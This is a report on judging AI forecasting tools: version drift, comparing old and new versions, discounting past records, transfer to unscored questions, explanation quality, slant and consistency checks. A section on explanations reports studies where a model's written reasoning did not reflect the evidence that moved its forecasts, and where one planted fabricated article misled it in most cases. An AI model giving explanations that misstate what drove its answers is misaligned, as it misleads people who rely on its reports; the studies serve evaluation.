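Changing the search service seems less risky. Eleven of Metaculus's spring bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups. The best, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, averaged 3.47 points (95% interval −2.04 to 8.99), and the news service AskNews averaged 3.23 (−0.29 to 6.76). Metaculus found no clear winner, and the best service kept changing in its tests over three earlier seasons. However, AskNews's interval was entirely above those of three weaker setups, so switching to a poor search service may still lower a bot's scores. The intervals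 are also too wide to show that the good services are equivalent.

### Why an unchanged tool drifts

A tool's accuracy can change even if its developer never touches it, partly because its training data gets older. Metaculus cites a benchmark called Daily Oracle, on which models' performance fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice questions over four years. Giving the models retrieved articles reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. FutureSearch suggests that search can't fully make up for old training data because knowing recent news may help a model search for the right things. Claude Opus 5 may have had this advantage in FutureSearch's tests, since it had been trained closer to the dates of the questions than its rivals.

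The services a tool depends on also change. A search company may alter its index or ranking, and a news site may start blocking automated readers. The model itself can change if the developer requests it by a general name, because the provider may point that name to its latest version. Requesting a dated version prevents this until the provider retires that version.

Two versions of a model with the same name can score very differently. In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus ran the June and October versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in otherwise identical bots. The October version averaged 3.6 points (−1.9 to 9) and the June version averaged −9.9 (−17.6 to −2.2).

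A developer can check for an unannounced model update without waiting for outcomes by saving a few hundred complete inputs, including the search results, and running them again every month. Since the inputs are identical, a shift in the probabilities larger than the usual variation between runs means that the model or its settings have changed.

Relative scores can also fall because the competition improved. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reports that Metaculus's simple GPT-4o bot finished fourth in the third quarter of 2024, 17th in the fourth quarter and 44th, second to last, in the first quarter of 2025. Metaculus takes this as a sign that the other bots were getting better. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) describes a related problem on leaderboards for models that forecast numerical series. If a leaderboard orders models by their average rank, adding a new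 model can move older ones down even though nobody has run them again.

The same paper shows that on GIFT-Eval, a leaderboard with 28 datasets, two entries typically have to be 6.8 rank places apart before the data can distinguish them, while neighbours in the top ten are typically 0.91 apart. Moving up one position on such a leaderboard is therefore almost no evidence that a developer's new version is better. A customer can separate a tool's own drift from changes in the field by tracking the tool's lead over a fixed reference, such as the market price at the scoring time.

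### Running the old and new versions together

The best evidence about a change comes from giving both versions the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. A developer can do this in five steps:

1. It defines the scored unit by listing everything that can affect a probability. The list includes the exact model version, reasoning effort, prompt, search service, number of runs, rule for combining them and any final adjustment, such as a cap.
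2. It logs every change with a date and attaches a version number to each forecast.
3. It keeps the old version running and gives both versions the same open questions at the same time.
4. After the outcomes arrive, it calculates the difference in score on each question and tests whether the average difference could be luck.
5. It publishes a separate record for each version, with the dates and number of questions.

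The log should include bug fixes and outages, because these can matter more than a new model. The maker of nostreambot, a successful open-source bot, reported that it lost 80 points on a single question because of one mistake with units, and about 150 points by missing ten questions.

The developer has to start the comparison before the provider retires the old model. ForecastBench is a convenient source of questions, since anyone can download its fortnightly sets of 500, as Bastani and colleagues explain. Running the second version is affordable. In autumn 2025, the 15 best prize-winning bots in Metaculus's survey cost about $1.40 per question, or $700 for a full ForecastBench round.

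*LiveHouse-TS* (2026), another benchmark for numerical series, applies similar rules. It scores each model only on data released after the model joined the benchmark, and one of its rankings compares each pair of models only on tasks that both attempted.

Some changes are so small that the developer can clear them on the first day. If the old version forecasts p, the new one forecasts p′ and the outcome is y, their Brier losses differ by

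(p′ − y)² − (p − y)² = (p′ − p)(p′ + p − 2y).

The second bracket lies between −2 and 2, so the average Brier score can change by at most twice the average distance between the two versions' forecasts. If a revised prompt moves forecasts by an average of half a percentage point, the Brier score on those questions can change by at most 0.01, however they resolve. This limit doesn't cover kinds of question missing from the sample. It also doesn't apply to the log score, which can change a lot when a forecast moves from 1% to 0.1%.

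For larger changes, the developer has to wait for outcomes. A reasonable aim is to show that the new version's Brier score is at most 0.01 worse. If the two versions are equally good, a one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs about 155 independent questions when the per-question differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, as they might after a minor edit. With a new model, the standard deviation could be 0.15, and the test would need about 1,390 questions. One round of ForecastBench might be enough for the edit, but the new model would need at least three, and more if many questions depend on the same events. A developer that tests several candidates and keeps the best also has to correct for that selection.

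Separate records matter because a combined one can hide how little is known about the current version. If a developer switches versions after 280 of 300 questions, the combined record contains 300 scored forecasts, but only 20 came from the version on sale. Metaculus asked outside entrants in its spring 2026 tournament how many versions of their main bot had forecast live. Entrants who used more versions did not clearly do better (correlation −0.12), so a customer shouldn't assume that frequent updates are improvements.

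### Discounting the old record

Often the customer has no side-by-side comparison, only the old record and a short new one. Suppose the old version's Brier score was 0.02 better than a benchmark's over 900 questions, with a standard error of 0.005, and the developer then changes the model. Suppose also that past changes to this tool and similar ones have shifted the true lead over the benchmark with a standard deviation of 0.015. That is large, equal to the improvement on ForecastBench between the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Grok preview a year later.

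Before the new version has made any scored forecasts, the best estimate of its lead is still 0.02, assuming that changes are as likely to hurt as to help. But the estimate is now much less certain. Its variance is the sum of the old record's sampling variance and the variance from the change:

0.005² + 0.015² = 0.00025.

The standard error has tripled to about 0.016, and the 95% interval has widened from 0.010–0.030 to between −0.011 and 0.051. The old version had clearly beaten the benchmark, but the interval now includes zero, so the new version might not beat it, even though there is no sign yet that it performs worse.

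The new version then answers 100 questions and does exactly as well as the benchmark, a lead of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.015. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives

(0.02/0.00025 + 0.00/0.000225) ÷ (1/0.00025 + 1/0.000225) ≈ 0.0095.

The updated standard error is about 0.011. An organisation that awards a credential to forecasting tools could handle the change in three ways, which lead to quite different conclusions:

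| Rule after a change | Evidence used | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 100 new questions | 0.000 | −0.029 to 0.029 |
| Carry over | All 1,000 questions, counted equally | 0.018 | 0.009 to 0.027 |
| Carry over at a discount | Old record discounted, then combined with the new one | 0.0095 | −0.012 to 0.031 |

Resetting the record is simple and hard to abuse, but it discards useful information and gives developers a reason to keep an outdated model so they don't lose the credential. Carrying the full record over lets a developer earn the credential with an expensive system and then sell a cheaper one. In the example, it also produces a confident claim that the tool beats the benchmark, when the only evidence from the current version shows no lead.

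The discount is the most accurate rule if the assumed variation is about right. It makes the 900 old questions count as about 90 new ones. Even an unlimited old record would count as only about 100, because more data about the old version can't reduce the uncertainty about what the change did. After two such changes with independent effects, the 900 questions would count as about 47.

The calculation depends on an estimate of the variation between versions, and a developer with three past versions has hardly any data for this. Using 0.005 instead of 0.015 would raise the estimated lead to 0.016, and using 0.03 would lower it to 0.004. Because the developer benefits from a low estimate of the variation, the organisation that awards the credential should make the estimate, using data on changes to many tools. The calculation also assumes that the effects of changes follow a normal distribution,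 but most changes may do almost nothing while a few introduce a serious bug. This is a good reason to look at the new version's worst misses as well as its average.

A side-by-side test removes most of this difficulty because it measures the effect of the change directly. If the two versions had scored equally well on the same new questions, with a standard error of 0.005 for the difference, the new version's estimated lead would still be 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.007, so the old record would have kept most of its value as evidence.

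A credential can carry over in full if the forecasts barely move or a side-by-side test shows no meaningful loss. After an untested change, the organisation should mark the credential as provisional and apply the discount. If the developer can't say what changed, the organisation has no basis for choosing a discount, and a reset is safer.

### Chat products that share a name with a scored entry

The largest unreported change may be from a leaderboard entry to the chat product of the same name. The best of Metaculus's own bots in spring 2026 was listed under GPT-5.1, but it ran that model at high reasoning effort with news from AskNews and combined five forecasts. Someone who asks a question in a chat window normally gets one answer, with a prompt, search service and reasoning effort that the company chose and may change at any time.

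A chat product with web search may match neither the bare models on ForecastBench's Baseline leaderboard nor the custom systems on its Tournament leaderboard. A reporter who uses such a product can reasonably treat the underlying model's record as evidence that the product might forecast well, but not as the product's own score.

A newsroom can check how closely the chat product matches the scored entry by asking the product 50 open questions on the same day the entry answers them. If the entry is on ForecastBench, the newsroom can compare the probabilities the next day. If they differ by ten points on average, the product needs its own record. Even if they are close, the newsroom should repeat the check occasionally, since the company may update the product without telling its users.

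## Judging whether the record says anything about other questions

People ask AI tools many questions that no tournament can score. A reporter may want to know why a currency collapsed, who ordered a massacre in the 1990s, or whether a new tariff will eliminate jobs. A public agency may ask about energy demand in 2050, and a reader may ask whether the law should allow assisted dying. Even if a tool's record is sound and the tool hasn't changed, the customer still has to decide how far that record supports its answers to questions like these.

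These questions go unscored for different reasons. Energy demand in 2050 will be known, but too late to be useful. The effect of a tariff on jobs can't be observed directly, because it depends on what would have happened without the tariff. The dispute about the massacre depends on documents and testimony, and historians may never agree. The question about assisted dying has no outcome to score, although a tool can forecast how a parliament will vote on it.

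### Reasons to expect the skill to carry over

Bastani and colleagues point out that forecasting requires gathering data, reasoning about causes, thinking in probabilities and combining information. Explaining a currency crisis requires much the same skills. Scoring also penalizes forecasters for treating a plausible story as nearly certain, which is a common fault in explanations too.

A model that forecasts well is probably good at other things, because different abilities tend to go together. According to Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between AI benchmarks is 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. Bastani and colleagues found that language models' Brier scores on ForecastBench improved by about 0.016 a year, over a period when models also got better at most other tasks. Good forecasts are weaker evidence about a complete tool, because a scaffold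 built for tournaments can improve forecasts without improving the model's knowledge of history.

Training experiments give more direct evidence because they compare the same model before and after training. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a model on forecasting questions also improved its calibration on a test of factual knowledge and two tests of academic reasoning. The model had learned something general about how confident to be. But all three tests have agreed answers, so they don't show whether the improvement extends to disputed questions.

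### The 2026 venture tournament

A live test on business ventures shows that models can forecast well on topics outside the usual tournaments. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked about 20 models to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects had launched after the models' training cutoffs and were still raising money. Csaszar and colleagues posted the predictions in a public archive before the outcomes were known.

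Each model read anonymous 500-word summaries of two projects at a time and picked the one it expected to raise more money. It compared every pair twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons, and each project's number of wins determined its place in that model's ranking. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, without digital help, while being filmed.

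| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Managers combined | 0.19 |
| Worst investor | 0.04 |

The lead of the best model, Gemini, over the managers is hard to attribute to luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and being the top scorer among many models could reflect luck as well as skill. In a second sample of 26 projects, correlations were somewhat lower, and the models' order matched the first only moderately (correlation 0.54). A ranking of models therefore carries over imperfectly even between two sets of Kickstarter projects.

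General ability only partly predicted forecasting performance. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, explained about a third of the variation between models, and scores on a test of broad academic knowledge explained almost none. Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom despite doing well on common benchmarks.

Who performed best also depended on the measure. The five projects that the managers ranked highest raised 85% as much as the true top five, whereas the best investor's five raised 50% as much. The managers made most of their mistakes among mediocre projects. An investment fund that wants to find the few big successes should therefore ask for a different score from one that wants a reliable ranking of every applicant. Neither score shows whether a model correctly identified why a project succeeded, or whether the venture would survive after raising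 the money.

### Transfer between subjects, question types and horizons

Paleka and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little evidence that results on forecasting benchmarks carry over to forecasting in general. They compared these benchmarks with ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures with too many dog breeds. Models trained on ImageNet still learned to recognise features useful for other pictures, but nobody had shown the same for forecasting.

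*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested models on 150 questions, divided equally among categories, and found large differences in performance by subject and by how the question was framed. Adding recent news helped in some categories and hurt in others. A developer therefore can't assume that a search tool that improves election forecasts will also improve technology forecasts.

An AI model's skill can be uneven even within science. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific advances into several kinds of question. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when picking the method behind an advance from four options, but 49% of the time when predicting whether an advance would happen by a certain date. Always answering No to the date questions would have scored 57%. For example, researchers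 found a drug that strengthened morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its side effects, which GPT-5.4 had doubted they would do.

The result is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it looks. Some of the yes-or-no questions were altered versions of real findings, so the answer could depend on a detail that no forecaster could have been expected to predict. GPT-5.4 also dated advances 9.5 months too late on average, but the test included only advances that had happened by March 2026, so even a forecaster with perfect judgement would look too slow if it allowed for later dates. Developers have since replaced all the models tested. The study is still a good reason not to assume that a model that knows how something would work can also predict whether it will happen.

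A record on yes-or-no questions may also be weak evidence of how well a tool answers other kinds of question. Metaculus's bots trailed the Pros by more on numeric and multiple-choice questions than on yes-or-no ones. Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench has had only yes-or-no questions, while most of Good Judgment's clients need a probability for each of several outcomes or a range of values. A tool could be good at forecasting whether an epidemic will exceed 10,000 cases and still badly underestimate the worst case.

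Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test. ForecastBench (Karger and colleagues) includes forecasts from seven days to ten years ahead, but nobody can score the ten-year forecasts from its first round until 2034. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) reports a backtest in which three models forecast the same questions from different simulated dates. Accuracy rose from about 62–65% in the first third of a question's life to 77–80% a day before it resolved. Extending that trend to 2050 would be guesswork, because forecasts decades ahead depend on events that a search for recent news can't find.

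### Right probabilities with wrong explanations

Some forecasting skill consists of picking the answer from candidates already mentioned in the news. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model trained for forecasting was right on 86–94% of questions when the articles it received mentioned the correct answer, and on 26–33% when they didn't. Part of the gap must arise because the questions in the first group were easier, since the press tends to mention likely winners. But a tool that relies on finding answers in articles will do much worse on a question whose answer nobody has written down. Relying on historical frequencies is another shortcut, especially on ForecastBench's dataset questions.

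The same model was easy to mislead. When Sarfati and colleagues added one fabricated article to each of 489 questions, the model used the false evidence and openly cited it in 81% of cases. This would be a serious weakness on a contested historical question, where propaganda may outnumber reliable sources.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the model's explanations reflected the evidence behind its forecasts. They removed one article at a time and asked for a new forecast. In 460 cases the probability moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those, or 23%, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. A reader comparing the two explanations in those 107 cases could not have told that the article had influenced the forecast. When a larger model from the same family had to answer immediately, two thirds of its answers matched those it gave after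 reasoning at length, and the reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Commercial tools use much stronger models, so these percentages may not apply to them.

Chi and colleagues scored explanations against a reconstruction of what had actually led to each outcome. Models searched for evidence, drew a diagram of the events they thought mattered, and gave a forecast:

| Forecast | Cited sources also in the reconstruction | Five key events identified |
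|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62.6% | 10.8% |
| Incorrect | 48.0% | 8.0% |

Correct forecasts had better sources than incorrect ones but identified hardly more of the key events. When the models searched without drawing a diagram, the difference in sources almost disappeared (63.7% against 61.5%). The share of key events identified was low partly because the test required a close match in wording and date. Human checkers also found factual errors in 23% of the reconstructed events they reviewed. Even so, the results give little reason to treat a correct forecast as proof of a correct causal account.

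### Scoring the explanations themselves

A customer who wants good explanations could score them separately. In Yang and colleagues' Prophet Arena, an AI judge rates how well a model chose its sources, extracted evidence, combined it, matched its probability to its reasoning and recognised uncertainty. People who rated 170 of the predictions gave marks within half a point of the AI judge's on average, out of a maximum of four. *TFRBench* (2026), which scores explanations of numerical forecasts, reports a correlation of 0.84 between two AI judges. Such agreement shows that different judges apply the criteria alike, but they could all still give high marks to the same plausible but false explanation.

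The largest test of whether good explanations go with accurate forecasts is *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studied human forecasters. A language model checked about 55,000 of their explanations from a forecasting tournament for 60 features, such as using base rates or oversimplifying. A score combining these features had a correlation of only 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, but 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. The score was better at identifying weak forecasters than at distinguishing the best.

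On the explanations that human raters marked, their marks had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the automated score. The raters also favoured long explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. An AI tool can easily write at length and mention base rates, whether or not it used them, so the link between explanations and accuracy that Karvetski and colleagues found for people may not hold for AI. Xu and colleagues likewise warn that a coherent account of an agent's steps may not support its conclusion. Bright Line Watch prints three AI tools' explanations beside their probabilities, but only the probabilities will be scored.

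### Slant on questions that nobody scores

A tool can forecast politics accurately and still describe it unfairly. Suppose a tool gives a rent cap an 80% chance of passing and then summarises only the research that favours rent caps. The result of the vote is some evidence about how good the forecast was, but not about whether the summary was fair.

Models show political leanings in other tests. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared how models would vote on parliamentary motions with how parties had voted. Leading models were left-leaning or centrist, with a clear bias against right-conservative parties. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. The models agreed more with left-leaning parties, and this tendency was strongest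 in the larger models. Their answers also changed with the language of the questions.

Agreeing with a party's policies is not a factual error, and neither study measured forecasting accuracy. But the result for larger models suggests that customers shouldn't expect slant to disappear as models become more capable. A newsroom can check for slant by giving the tool two versions of a question that differ only in which party proposed the policy, then comparing the answers.

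### Checking logical consistency

Probabilities can be tested against each other without waiting for an outcome. For any two events A and B,

P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

Suppose A is that Serbia joins the European Union by 2045, B is that Moldova does, and a tool answers four separate questions:

| Event | Tool's forecast | Smallest consistent adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 27.5% |
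| B | 40% | 37.5% |
| A or B | 40% | 42.5% |
| A and B | 20% | 22.5% |

The first two forecasts add up to 70% and the last two to 60%. These sums must be equal, so at least one forecast is wrong. If the tool had to trade at these prices, a trader could sell it $1 contracts on A and on B for a total of 70 cents, buy $1 contracts on "A or B" and "A and B" from it for a total of 60 cents, and keep the 10-cent difference whatever happens. If both countries join, the trader owes two dollars and receives two. If only one joins, the trader owes one dollar and receives one. If neither joins, the trader owes and receives nothing.

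*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures inconsistency by the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against the forecasts. It includes conditional forecasts, where the probability of A and B must equal the probability of A times the probability of B if A happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applied the idea to stock market forecasts and found that inconsistency was common and often large.

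Removing an inconsistency also slightly improves the forecasts overall. In the example, moving each forecast by 2.5 points lowers the total squared error by 0.0025, whichever countries join. But an individual forecast can get worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) illustrates this with linked election forecasts, where forcing two numbers to agree can make an accurate one worse. It proposes that the model instead reconsider both questions using all the evidence it gathered for either.

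Passing the consistency check is only weak evidence that a tool's forecasts are accurate. A tool that gives 50% for A, 50% for B, 75% for "A or B" and 25% for "A and B", whatever the events, will always pass, though its answers use no information about the events. The check is useful for rejecting a tool or finding answers that need another look.

### Predicting what experts will later say

When a question has no outcome to score a forecast against, an agency can sometimes ask the tool to predict opinion instead. For example, it could ask what share of a named panel of economists will say in 2028 that a tariff reduced employment, then score the forecast against the panel's answers.

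Reciprocal scoring similarly rewards people for predicting another group's forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2021 experiment by Ezra Karger and others that randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, a proper scoring rule or no reward for accuracy. The reciprocal scoring group was slightly less accurate than the proper scoring group, but not significantly so, and it spent as much time and consulted as many sources. Nobody knows how well reciprocal scoring would work for AI tools or for questions very unlike those in the experiment.

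The method rewards a tool for predicting the panel's answers, including its mistakes. If a tool has good evidence that the tariff led to job losses but expects only 20% of the panel to say so, it scores best by answering 20%. Csaszar and colleagues raise the same problem about earlier work in which a model's ratings of start-ups correlated with those of venture capitalists, since both could have had the same biases. On moral questions, correctly predicting which views are common among philosophers or the public doesn't settle which views are right.

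### Short-term indicators

If an event is distant, a customer can score forecasts of earlier developments that should make it more or less likely. The experts consulted for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) thought it was important to know how well long-term forecasting works, but rated this the least feasible of the questions they were given. They thought it was more feasible to find ways to validate forecasts, such as with historical data or near-term progress.

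FutureSearch's tool gave a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Suppose the tool also says that a fall of 15% by 2030 has a 60% chance if the rate is going to halve, and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the fall happens, the probability of halving should rise to

(0.07 × 0.60) ÷ (0.07 × 0.60 + 0.93 × 0.10) = 31%.

If the 15% fall doesn't happen, the probability of the 2040 outcome should drop to about 3%. In 2030 the agency can score the tool's forecast of the fall, but not the 60% and 10% that connect it to 2040. If the 10% should have been 30%, the fall would justify a probability of only 13%. A tool can therefore have an excellent record on indicators and still be wrong about what they imply. Indicators also can't account for surprises after 2030, such as a new virus or vaccine.

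### Matching a record to a use

A customer can find out how much of a record applies to its own work in five steps:

1. List the questions that staff will put to the tool, for example all those they asked last month.
2. Label each by subject, time until the outcome, type of answer and whether a public price exists. Mark separately those that will never have an outcome.
3. Have somebody who hasn't seen the scores select the questions in the record with the same labels.
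4. Calculate the tool's lead over a suitable benchmark on those questions alone, with a margin of error that allows for related events.
5. Report the result for each kind of question, and write "no scored evidence" where the record has no match.

Suppose a foreign ministry wants forecasts about conflicts three to twelve months ahead. Only 36 of the 600 questions in a tool's record are of this kind. On the other 564, the tool's Brier score is 0.03 better than the benchmark's, with a standard error of 0.006. On the 36, the two scores are equal, with a standard error of 0.025, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.049 to 0.049. That is too few questions to show whether the tool is better or worse than the benchmark on such questions, and the ministry can't use the tool's overall lead as evidence about conflicts. It would need about 200 independent conflict questions for an 80%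 chance of detecting a true lead of 0.03.

The ministry can also use the rest of the record to estimate the lead on conflicts, giving it less weight, as it would an old version's record when judging a new version of a tool. If leads vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 0.02, the combined estimate for conflicts is 0.018, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.049. The ministry can't extend this method to moral or historical disputes, because there are no scored leads on them from which to estimate the variation.

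For the questions at the start of this section, the ministry or newsroom might write:

| Question | Closest evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Will the tariff cost jobs? | Forecasts of employment with the tariff in place | Employment without it |
| Why did the currency collapse? | Forecasts of other currency crises | Whether the stated cause is right |
| What will energy demand be in 2050? | Forecasts for the next few years | The link from those years to 2050 |
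| Who ordered the massacre? | No scored evidence | The whole answer |
| Should the law allow assisted dying? | No scored evidence | The whole answer |

Where the last column reads "the whole answer", a newsroom should check the tool's sources and arguments as it would an unknown contributor's, and leave the forecasting score out of the article.
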